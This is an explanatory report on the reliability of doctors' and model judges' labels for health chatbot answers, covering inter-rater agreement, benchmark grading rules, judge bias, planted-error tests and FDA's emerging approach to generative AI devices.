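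An outdated rule does more damage than random grading mistakes, because it systematically favours the more old-fashioned of two chatbots.

The best evidence that panels can anticipate later research concerns carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck to prevent strokes. A panel rated it in 1984, when there had been only one randomised trial. Six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings in 44 scenarios and refuted none. But those scenarios represented only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and one procedure is too few to tell how often panels are right. Fitch and colleagues also warn that any set of criteria may become obsolete.

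Labels on individual answers go out of date as well, because the doctors who write them share the beliefs of their time. A written rule is easier to update, because the developer can correct it once when the evidence changes and then regrade the answers it affected. With 5,000 separate labels, nobody may know which ones depended on the old advice. Every rule should therefore include a date and the evidence behind it, and someone should be responsible for reviewing it.

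The developer should also review cases where a chatbot breaks a rule but gives a good reason, since the South African hospital study suggests that the AI is sometimes right and the panel wrong. Where the evidence is weak, a panel can make some advice optional rather than required, so that a chatbot loses no points for departing from custom.

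## How far can a label of harm be trusted?

A panel's rule can specify what an answer about chest pain must contain, but graders still have to judge how much harm a bad answer could do. For decades, hospitals have asked doctors to make a similar judgment by reading the records of patients who died and deciding whether better care would have saved them. Like a chatbot's graders, these doctors have to imagine what would have happened with different care, and no test can confirm their conclusions.

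### Deaths that better care might have prevented

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate relied on earlier studies in which doctors reviewed records. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* points out that those studies never formally assessed how reliably the doctors judged preventability.

In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, fourteen internists (specialists in adult medicine) reviewed 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others who read the same record nearly always disagreed, as KFF Health News' *JAMA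 Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports. After allowing for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good health with the best care.

Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the Institute's report, replied in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He objected that elderly veterans at seven hospitals don't represent the country, and that 6% of 111 is only seven patients, so the 0.5% is based on very few deaths. He suspected that many reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors were less common than the Institute had reported. He also thought it unethical to discount an error because the patient would soon have died anyway. Finally, he noted that the 6% was close to the 8% in one of the studies behind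 the Institute's estimate.

Leape was right about the sample, but the similarity between 6% and 8% is weaker evidence than he suggests. Both studies counted deaths that one or a few doctors had called preventable, so both estimates could be too high for the same reason.

The argument about dying patients is about what to count. Reviewers should allow for a short prognosis when they estimate how much life is lost to errors, but not when they look for errors to fix. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that nobody should take the result to mean that errors are unimportant. A developer has to make the same choice about what to count when a chatbot tells someone with weeks to live the wrong dose of a painkiller.

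### Whether something went wrong, and whether it mattered

Later studies also found that doctors seldom agree on which deaths were preventable. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.27 for 191 British deaths and 0.23 for Hayward and Hofer's records. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, a hospital would have to average 12 reviews of each record to reach 0.8. After the researchers removed the effect of inconsistent reviewing, less than 1% of deaths counted as probably or definitely preventable.

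In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 to 100. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the mean of four. These figures are inconsistent under the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives a reliability of only 0.39 for the mean of four reviewers if one reviewer's is 0.14. Reaching 0.68 would require a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.35. The researchers may have used different versions of the intraclass correlation, but they don't explain the gap. The 0.68 is therefore poor evidence that four reviewers are enough.

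Doctors agree more about whether care injured a patient than about whether the injury was preventable. A committee at a Dutch hospital reviewed 50 records a second time without seeing its earlier verdicts. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a kappa between the two reviews of 0.64 for injury and 0.32 for preventability. In each review, one member studied the record and presented it to the others, and the committee discussed the case. When a different member did this the second time, kappa for preventability was 0.03. That figure comes from a handful of injuries and has a confidence interval from 0 to 0.55, but it suggests that a committee's verdict can depend on who describes the case.

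People grading a chatbot's answers would probably also find it easier to agree that a dose is wrong than to agree on whether the mistake would hurt anyone. This is another reason to record the two judgements separately.

People who grade a chatbot's answers also have less to go on than hospital reviewers, because they usually can't see how the patient fared. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), which covers reviews of 313 frail older patients, reviewers agreed more about how the patients had fared than about how well staff had managed them, and no measure of management had a reliability above 0.40.

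The wording of the question and the choice of reviewers can change the reported rate of preventable harm as much as the quality of care does. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths in England and judged 3.6% more likely than not to have been avoidable. Including deaths with only slight evidence of avoidability would have raised this to 10%. Under the stricter definition, the rate fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues also mention sicker patients, a reworded question and a growing reluctance to criticise other clinicians as possible explanations.

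External reviewers may judge care more harshly than internal ones. *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, a review of studies of life-threatening complications in pregnancy and childbirth, cites a study in which external reviewers judged 55% of severe haemorrhages preventable, compared with 22% for internal reviewers. A developer whose own medical staff grade its chatbot should check whether outside doctors would find more harm.

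### When dangerous answers are rare

Even a fairly good grader will produce mostly false alarms if few answers are dangerous. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 answers, or 2%, are truly dangerous. A doctor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That makes 160 correct flags and 490 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers are dangerous. In general:

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

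Here *p* is the share of answers that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous answers the doctor catches, and *f* is the share of safe answers the doctor wrongly flags. If 20% of the answers were dangerous instead of 2%, the same doctor's flags would be correct 80% of the time.

A second or third doctor can help, but the result depends on how many of them must agree. The table assumes that all the doctors are equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated:

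| Who must flag the answer | Dangerous answers caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Apparent rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, working alone | 160 | 490 | 25% | 6.5% |
| Either of two | 192 | 956 | 17% | 11.5% |
| Both of two | 128 | 25 | 84% | 1.5% |
| At least two of three | 179 | 71 | 72% | 2.5% |
| All three | 102 | 1 | 99% | 1.0% |

Requiring two doctors to agree before an answer is flagged as dangerous makes most flags correct, but it misses 36% of the dangerous answers. The same chatbot appears to give dangerous advice from 1.0% to 11.5% of the time, even when the doctors grading it are equally good.

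Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found the same problem when they simulated reviews of hospital deaths. A majority vote of three reviewers could overstate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with using 50 reviewers for each death. They warn of substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20% and reviewers are not very reliable.

A developer who knows how often its doctors make mistakes can correct the apparent rate:

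true rate = (apparent rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For one doctor, this is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%, which is right. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.5% would mean that 3.3% of answers were dangerous, and if it were 6%, the true rate would be 0.7%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that somebody has already established are safe.

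### Three votes for "severe"

NOHARM labels an error severe only if all three of its doctors call it severe. Otherwise, the rating drops one level, for example to moderate. Wu and colleagues require unanimity because judgements of severe harm are noisy.

The rule makes sense for the way NOHARM counts. Each case has about 42 possible actions, and one severe error is enough to put the whole case in the headline rate. Suppose none of the 42 is truly severe, but each doctor wrongly rates 5% of them as severe. If one doctor set the labels, 88% of cases would contain at least one false "severe". A majority of three doctors would reduce this to 26%, and unanimity to about 0.5%, again assuming unrelated mistakes. (A false label affects a system's score only if the system gets that action wrong.)

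But unanimity also lets the most lenient doctor overrule the other two. If each doctor independently recognises 80% of the truly severe errors, all three will agree on only 51% of them. NOHARM's published rates therefore probably leave out some errors that most doctors would call severe. Those errors still affect the benchmark's main score, which weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24, but an error that two of the three doctors call severe can lose two-thirds of its weight.

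The headline rate would also fall if the team recruited more doctors and still required them all to agree. Nine doctors who each independently recognised 80% of severe errors would unanimously flag only 13% of them, so the same AI systems would look much safer. Unanimity works for comparing systems against one fixed set of labels, but it is a poor way to find dangerous answers that need fixing, because an answer that worries one doctor is worth reading even if two others passed it.

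### Why published rates differ

In late 2024, researchers asked four chatbots 222 short questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were "problematic". The share rated "unsafe" ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

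An answer was problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, so confusing writing or a failure to ask about the patient's history was enough. It was unsafe if some part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. Taken literally, that definition misses harm caused by what an answer leaves out. Such omissions have a separate category, "missing important info", and one of the study's examples is a chatbot that doesn't tell a parent that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care. A physician could apply both labels, but since omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in NOHARM, the unsafe rates may be too low.

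The rates of unsafe answers may also be too high, because only one physician graded each question. The same physician graded all four chatbots' answers to a question, which makes the comparison between chatbots fairer, but we can't tell how often a second physician would have agreed. If the physicians wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, all of Claude's unsafe labels could be false alarms. GPT-4o's true rate of unsafe answers would still be about 11%, assuming the physicians caught 80% of them.

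A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, produced a much higher figure. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

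Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% is 33 of 64 replies, all about the same four cases. Two were worsening asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. When given the basic versions of the four cases, ChatGPT Health made the mistake in only one. Sixteen versions of one case can show whether a chatbot is consistent, but they provide much less information than sixteen different emergencies.

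The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the basic versions of the four emergencies to six other models in several formats:

| Wording of the case | Form of the reply | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | One letter | 17% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
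| A patient's own style | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text reply that counted as a mistake had told the person to get care the same day. The scale had no category between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to an emergency department now, so same-day advice was placed in the lower category. Adding a "same day" category would have changed the number of mistakes even though the advice stayed the same.

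This criticism shows that the 52% is unstable, but the advice may still have been unsafe, because someone with ketoacidosis who waits until the evening could become critically ill. The format also doesn't always push the rate in the same direction. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text replies, but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to pick a letter. No standard correction could therefore convert rates from one format to the other.

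The published rates measure quite different things:

| Study | What counted | Who decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Answer below a specialist's standard | One physician | 21.6% to 43.2% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Answer that could harm someone who acts on it | One physician | 5% to 13% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Emergency given too little urgency | Three physicians set the correct urgency | 52% |
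| Wu and colleagues | Case with potential for severe harm | Three physicians, unanimously | 2.9% to 24.6% |

The 52% applies only to emergencies, which are presumably a small share of the questions people ask. If 2% of questions were emergencies, a chatbot that got half of them wrong would make this mistake in 1% of all its answers, although this could still be its most serious fault.

### From a dangerous answer to a harmed person

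All these labels describe what could happen if someone followed the advice, and people often don't. In an Oxford trial, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). When researchers gave the descriptions directly to chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used any other source they chose. The chatbots date from 2024, but labels on their answers to the full descriptions would have badly overstated how much they helped participants.

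Doctors also leave out useful advice. Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six NOHARM cases each. They could use only conventional references for two cases, consult GPT-5.4 for two, and use any tool for the other two. The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone.

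Some of those omissions may not have been mistakes. The automated scoring often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it, and some physicians may not have thought that counselling or follow-up belonged in the plan. The study scored written plans, so it can't show whether any patient would have done better.

Two chatbots with the same rate of dangerous answers can do different amounts of harm, because people may ignore bad advice. Suppose both give dangerous advice in 2% of answers. The first sounds certain, and 30% of the people who receive its dangerous advice follow it. The second suggests checking with a pharmacist, and only 10% follow it. In a million answers, 6,000 people would follow dangerous advice from the first chatbot and 2,000 from the second.

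Even those numbers don't measure how much harm a chatbot causes, because some of these people would have done something equally dangerous without it. Others would have done nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of NOHARM's cases. Doctors who read a dead patient's record have to guess what would have happened otherwise. A developer can find out more directly by randomly assigning people either to use the chatbot or to do what they normally would, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

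## Can a language model replace one of the graders?

Having two or three doctors read every answer is slow and expensive, so HealthBench, NOHARM and the other large benchmarks leave most of the marking to a model judge. On ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark, the judge marks one criterion at a time, as on HealthBench, and gives a short reason for each verdict. Zheng and colleagues count any unreadable output as "not met". Each case has 30 criteria, so a doctor can later check 30 separate decisions for each reply.

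NOHARM needs an extra step because its AI systems write free-text plans, while its doctors rated a list of about 42 actions per case. One model picks out the separate actions in a plan and matches them to the list, and a second model corrects the matches. Each listed action is then labelled as fully, partly or not addressed. The doctors' earlier ratings, rather than the models, determine whether including or omitting an action was an error, and how serious the error was.

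### Checking a judge against doctors

To validate a judge, researchers have it grade answers that doctors have also graded, then compare its agreement with the doctors to the doctors' agreement with one another. Wu and colleagues did this for NOHARM with 1,410 labels from three doctors. They also tried two other models in the reviewing step, and the result barely changed.

Comparing a model judge with doctors is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. Philipp and colleagues tried to ensure this with their German flashcard questions by comparing each of their ten physicians with the majority of the other nine, and nine model judges with the majority of all ten. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a similar test, which compared a jury of ten models with the majority vote of seven physicians on whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts.

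| Study | Measure | Judge | Doctors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.78 | Both: individual physicians |
| Philipp and colleagues | Kappa | 0.69 (best of nine) | 0.71 | Both: a physician majority |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Kappa | 0.81 | 0.67 | Both: a physician majority |
| Zheng and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (trained judge) | 0.77 | Both: a group of physicians |
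| Hisada and colleagues | Kappa | 0.70 (best of nine) | 0.51 | Judge: the adjudicated label. Doctors: each other |
| *MedHELM* | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 | Judge: the clinicians' average. Clinicians: each other |

In the first four rows, a good judge does about as well as a doctor, and sometimes better. The judge looks better than it is in the last two rows, because an average or an adjudicated label contains less random error than one doctor's verdict and is easier to match.

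In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts before adjudication. If adjudication upheld every shared verdict and sided with one of the two physicians on the rest, each physician matched the final label 87.8% of the time on average, a kappa of about 0.76. That is higher than the judge's 0.70, but the comparison favors the physicians because their own verdicts helped set the label. In MedHELM, a third clinician would be expected to reach an ICC of about 0.50 with the average of two others. The jury reached 0.47, which is no evidence that it does better than a clinician.

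In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' verdicts. The trained model agreed with two groups of physicians more closely than the groups agreed with each other. It was tested on answers from 11 chatbots whose answers were not used in training. But those answers seem to have been to the same 250 cases used in training, so the model might do worse on new cases.

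A judge can also agree reasonably well with doctors and still be much stricter. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the Chinese criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Four of the top five chatbots stayed in the top five when the trained judge replaced GPT-5.1, so strictness affected the scores more than the ranking. A developer that requires a fixed score for release, such as 50%, could pass or fail the same chatbot depending on the judge.

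### Gaps and planted errors

The results are much worse when a judge has to work out for itself what an answer lacks. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether answers to patients left out important information. It used two datasets. The first had 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and clinicians had recorded what each answer omitted and how much harm that could do. The second had 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

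The researchers measured the judges by AUC, which here is the chance that a judge scores a complete answer above an incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, doctors would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers. Reading a random 90% would have caught about as many, so the judges didn't help decide which answers a doctor should see.

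The HealthBench half of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Doctors wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 graded the answers against them, and an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than 75%. A low AUC there partly reflects disagreement between two models. AUC was even lower, at 0.49 to 0.56, on the other set, where clinicians recorded the omissions themselves. The strongest judge in the study was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, so current models may do better. Clinicians might also disagree with one another about which omissions matter, which would lower the AUC of even a good judge.

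When a judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they gave the same reason only 24.6% of the time and entirely different reasons 30.2% of the time. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician rated the answer incomplete because it didn't warn about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's reason was that it didn't list symptoms that should make her stop or conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that rule out lifting. Both points seem reasonable, but a developer who used the judge's reasons to improve the answer would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

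Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested mostly errors of commission. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to benchmark questions and had another model introduce one mistake into each without changing the rest. The 13 kinds of mistake included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and omitted critical steps. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they thought the mistake would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

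A judge then scored the original and the altered answer against the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered version 59.9% of the time on HealthBench and about 50% of the time on HealthBench Professional. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change a patient's care, yet these were among the mistakes the rubrics detected worst.

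For example, under the made-up rubric for the tired patient, the reply that advised seeing a doctor scored 13 out of 15. Suppose it had added, "Until then, take 50,000 units of vitamin D every day." That dose can be toxic if someone takes it for months, but no criterion mentions vitamin D doses, so the reply would lose no points. It would also gain two points for naming a nutrient whose deficiency causes tiredness, which would bring it to a perfect score.

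A better judge would not fix that score, because the original judge applied every criterion correctly. When Farrow and colleagues had two other models regrade HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result. A doctor who marked only the listed criteria would produce the same tie. But a doctor who reads the whole reply may well notice the dose and can report it, whereas a judge that receives one criterion at a time has nowhere to record it.

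Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each kind of mistake, caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but the judge also flagged real studies as invented, particularly recent ones. The second, checking each claim in an answer against search results, was more promising. It caught about 78% of the inserted mistakes among 380 pairs that had tied, including many wrong doses, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but a doctor would still have to read more than half of the answers.

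Model judges also rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues let both physicians and models abstain when grading. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the easiest answers and 13.7% of the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of the strongest gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so they don't penalize a model for giving a verdict where a physician would have abstained.

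### Matching a list and finding what is missing

The favourable studies mostly asked judges to match an answer to something already written down, such as a fact, an action or a criterion. The unfavourable ones required judges to notice something that nobody had written down, which a judge can do poorly even if it is good at matching.

A result from DeLucia and colleagues supports this explanation. When the same three judges received the doctors' own criteria for the HealthBench conversations, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The comparison is circular because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to create the labels, so DeLucia and colleagues rightly don't treat it as evidence of agreement with doctors. It does show that different models reach similar verdicts once they have the doctors' criteria. On the pregnancy and mental health questions, the judges used criteria that a model had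 written, and their AUC stayed at 0.50 to 0.51. So the benefit seems to come from the content of the doctors' criteria, and breaking the task into small steps is not enough.

This also means doctors still have to write the grading criteria when a model judge reads the answers. If they fail to foresee a danger, the judge won't mark it in any answer.

High average agreement can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a judge and a doctor each give 1,000 verdicts, of which 30 concern missing emergency advice. If the judge gets all 30 wrong and matches the doctor on 97% of the others, overall agreement is still 94%. Shin and colleagues report, as a reassuring result, that their judge gave full marks to only 2 seriously wrong answers in a sample of 1,200. But the judge gave the lowest score to only about 1% of answers in the study, so the sample probably contained only about 15 seriously wrong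 answers, and the judge would have given full marks to more than one in ten of them.

When doctors disagree among themselves, a judge's agreement with them is also weak evidence that it grades well. Three psychiatrists rated replies to mental health messages, and a judge could agree with them as closely as they agreed with one another and still be a poor guide to which replies are safe. If doctors share a mistake, as in the iron tablets example, a judge that repeats it gets a higher agreement score.

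The same division would apply if an AI system replaced one reviewer on a clinical trial's endpoint committee. Checking whether a hospital stay lasted 12 hours, or whether the file records two physical signs of heart failure, is matching, but deciding whether heart failure or a chest infection was the main reason for the admission takes more than matching. A system that only matched would also reject likely cases of heart failure when nobody had written down the signs, as the PARAGON-HF committee did.

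Trials offer a better standard for judging such a system than most chatbot studies have. The two TECOS committees, working separately with the same definition, agreed on 82.7% of cases. A system that agreed with the first committee that often would match it as well as the second expert committee did. The sponsor would still need to know whether the system's mistakes were equally common in both arms of the trial, since that determines whether they only make the drug's effect harder to detect or bias the estimate of it.

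### Is the judge independent of the chatbot?

In double reading, the second reader is valuable because their mistakes differ from the first reader's. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. For example, if the model is wrong about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the chatbot may recommend the drug and the judge may then mark that answer as correct.

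Philipp and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other model families. Four of five models passed their own answers more often than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Judges also favoured answers from related models in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. Some of these gaps may reflect general leniency, because the researchers did not subtract how lenient each judge was towards everyone else's answers. Even so, a gap of 8 points is larger than many differences between competing chatbots.

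*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. The model that wrote the answers was the most lenient grader, but only slightly more lenient than the next. The study had no doctors' labels to compare against, so it can't show whether that model was too lenient or the others were too strict.

The simplest precaution against favouritism is to use a judge from a different company than the chatbot's and check the result with a judge from a third. Wu and colleagues mainly used Google's models as the judge. They found that OpenAI's models still scored highest among general-purpose models when either Google's or Anthropic's models did the judging, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead. A developer should also avoid testing a chatbot with the judge that helped to train it. Farrow and colleagues point out that rubric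 scores are now used as rewards in training, so a mistake the rubric misses goes unpenalised in both training and testing.

### Are several judges better than one?

A jury of models, like a panel of doctors, helps only if its members make different mistakes. The evidence that juries help is mixed. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the jury of ten agreed with physicians far better than any single member did, and a cheaper jury of three was also statistically no worse than a single physician. But the best five-model jury that Philipp and colleagues found had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for its strongest member alone. They chose that jury using the same questions they tested it on, which should have inflated its kappa.

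One likely reason for the difference is that Philipp and colleagues' strongest judge was much better than the rest, so the others could outvote it when it was right. Those other judges may also have made the same mistakes as one another. Low agreement between judges doesn't prove that their mistakes are independent. In the study by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, which could mean that the judges detected different dangers or that some of them scored almost at random. Distinguishing between these explanations would require doctors' labels or answers with planted mistakes.

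Using models from different companies probably helps. When Wu and colleagues had models revise medical advice, the results scored 2.6 points higher on NOHARM's main score if a model revised another model's advice instead of its own. But the study tested writing advice rather than grading it, and the strength of the final model mattered more than the mix of models.

### Who settles a disagreement with the judge?

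If a doctor and a model judge disagree, a second doctor should decide without first seeing the judge's reasons, which can be persuasive. In a study by Shin and colleagues, three radiologists graded 1,200 answers without seeing the judge's scores. They then met with a senior colleague to review 65 disputed answers, this time with the judge's scores and explanations. Agreement among the radiologists on these answers, measured by AC1, rose from 0.13 to 0.85, and the panel adopted the judge's scoring for about 90% of them.

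The judge agreed with 90.5% of the panel's 1,200 verdicts, only slightly above its 88.8% to 89.9% agreement with individual radiologists, so its influence on a few disputed answers had little effect on the overall figure. But in a project where the doctors and the judge disagreed on a fifth of cases, the same procedure would let the judge set much of the standard used to grade it.

Some of the judge's influence on the radiologists was helpful, however. In 10 of the 65 cases, they lowered their scores after the judge pointed to an invented finding or an omission, the kind of missed detail that discussion between doctors also corrects well. A developer can keep this benefit by having the second doctor record a verdict before reading the judge's reasons, then record any change separately. The developer can then measure the judge against the first verdict and may get a better label from the revised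 one.

Doctors also need to check a random sample of the cases where the judge and the first doctor agree, as with the retinal photographs in Thailand.

### What happens when the judge is updated?

Companies regularly replace the models behind their services, and a new judge may mark differently even if the rubric stays the same. A newer or more powerful model isn't always a better judge. Hisada and colleagues tried nine models, and the one that agreed most with physicians was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode off. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with them least, though still more than the physicians agreed with each other. A developer can also store a copy of an open model, so that the judge never changes.

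A judge's verdicts vary somewhat even without an update. When Hisada and colleagues' judge graded the same answers twice against unchanged criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. A developer who reruns the same judge on a set of 1,000 verdicts that doctors have also labelled should therefore expect about 73 to change. If 150 change after an update, the update has probably altered how the judge grades. The direction of the changes also matters, because if 100 of those verdicts move from "not met" to "met" and 50 move the other way, the share of criteria met rises by five percentage points although no answer has improved.

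The developer should also have the new judge regrade the old chatbot's answers. Suppose the old chatbot scored 60% with the old judge and the new chatbot scores 64% with the new judge. If the new judge gives the old chatbot 63%, only one of the four points of improvement comes from the chatbot.

Old answers can't reveal every problem, because a new chatbot may make mistakes that no earlier one made. Doctors therefore need to label some of the new chatbot's answers too, even if the judge hasn't changed.

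## What should govern labelling before a health chatbot is released?

In the United States, the closest thing to a rule on how doctors should grade a health chatbot's answers is a non-binding discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the FDA issued on 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit. The agency has received more than 500 comments on it, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on earlier kinds of AI in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

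It is also unclear whether the rules would cover an ordinary chatbot. FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, and containing AI is not enough to meet it. A product that its maker offers as a treatment for depression fairly clearly does. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the agency's advisers discussed such "AI therapists" in November 2025. The case of a general chatbot that someone asks about tiredness is much less clear, and Covington points out that the discussion paper doesn't specify which functions count.

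The agency also updated two existing policies on 6 January 2026, one on low-risk wellness products and one on software that supports clinical decisions. Boubker (2026) writes in *Digital Health Policy* that both touch on chatbots. The decision-support policy depends partly on whether a health professional can check the basis for a recommendation. Patients usually can't, and FDA is considering whether that makes software for patients riskier, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to presuming that it does. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that information to discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose now. That is true of those two examples, but many chatbot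 users never have the later appointment.

### What FDA suggests about grading

The discussion paper is still useful because it describes the kind of testing FDA might one day expect. Companies would finalise the scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and pass mark before testing, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, adds in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the adjudicators would be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, even when an adjudicator is a language model.

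After these tests, companies would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from old patient records, to trained actors playing patients, to clinicians judging real cases, to a full clinical study. Even this paper allows the clinicians to be either blinded or unblinded, a choice that can bias the result.

FDA also has to decide what "good enough" means. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two suggested standards: the consensus of a qualified panel and "a median clinician in practice". These can give opposite results. Individual retina specialists in Google's project missed about a fifth of the disease that their panel eventually agreed on, so software that missed as much would match a typical specialist but fall well short of the panel.

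Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the paper for not explaining how a company should derive its pass mark, and notes that sample sizes are also undecided. Her objection is serious because a company could follow the procedure but learn little from it if the pass mark it fixed in advance was lenient.

European device law also depends on the purpose a product's maker declares, so a general chatbot can fall outside it. Two reporting guidelines apply more widely. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose. Both are about what researchers disclose, so a study can use a single grader and still comply with either, as long as it says so.

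Labelling isn't much better for regulated products. Ong and colleagues reviewed 36 AI products for eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. Of the 167 datasets used to test their accuracy, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The studies didn't report a number for the other 32%. Most reported the graders' profession, but many described them only as "trained", "experienced" or "expert".

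Some of the datasets with no stated number may have had excellent labels, but readers of the studies can't tell. Only 27% of the 131 studies reported which software version they had tested. Seven of the 36 products had no peer-reviewed evidence, though their makers may have given regulators unpublished studies. All three products with US approval had gone through prospective trials at several centres, whereas several European approvals relied on existing data.

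### What developers disclose

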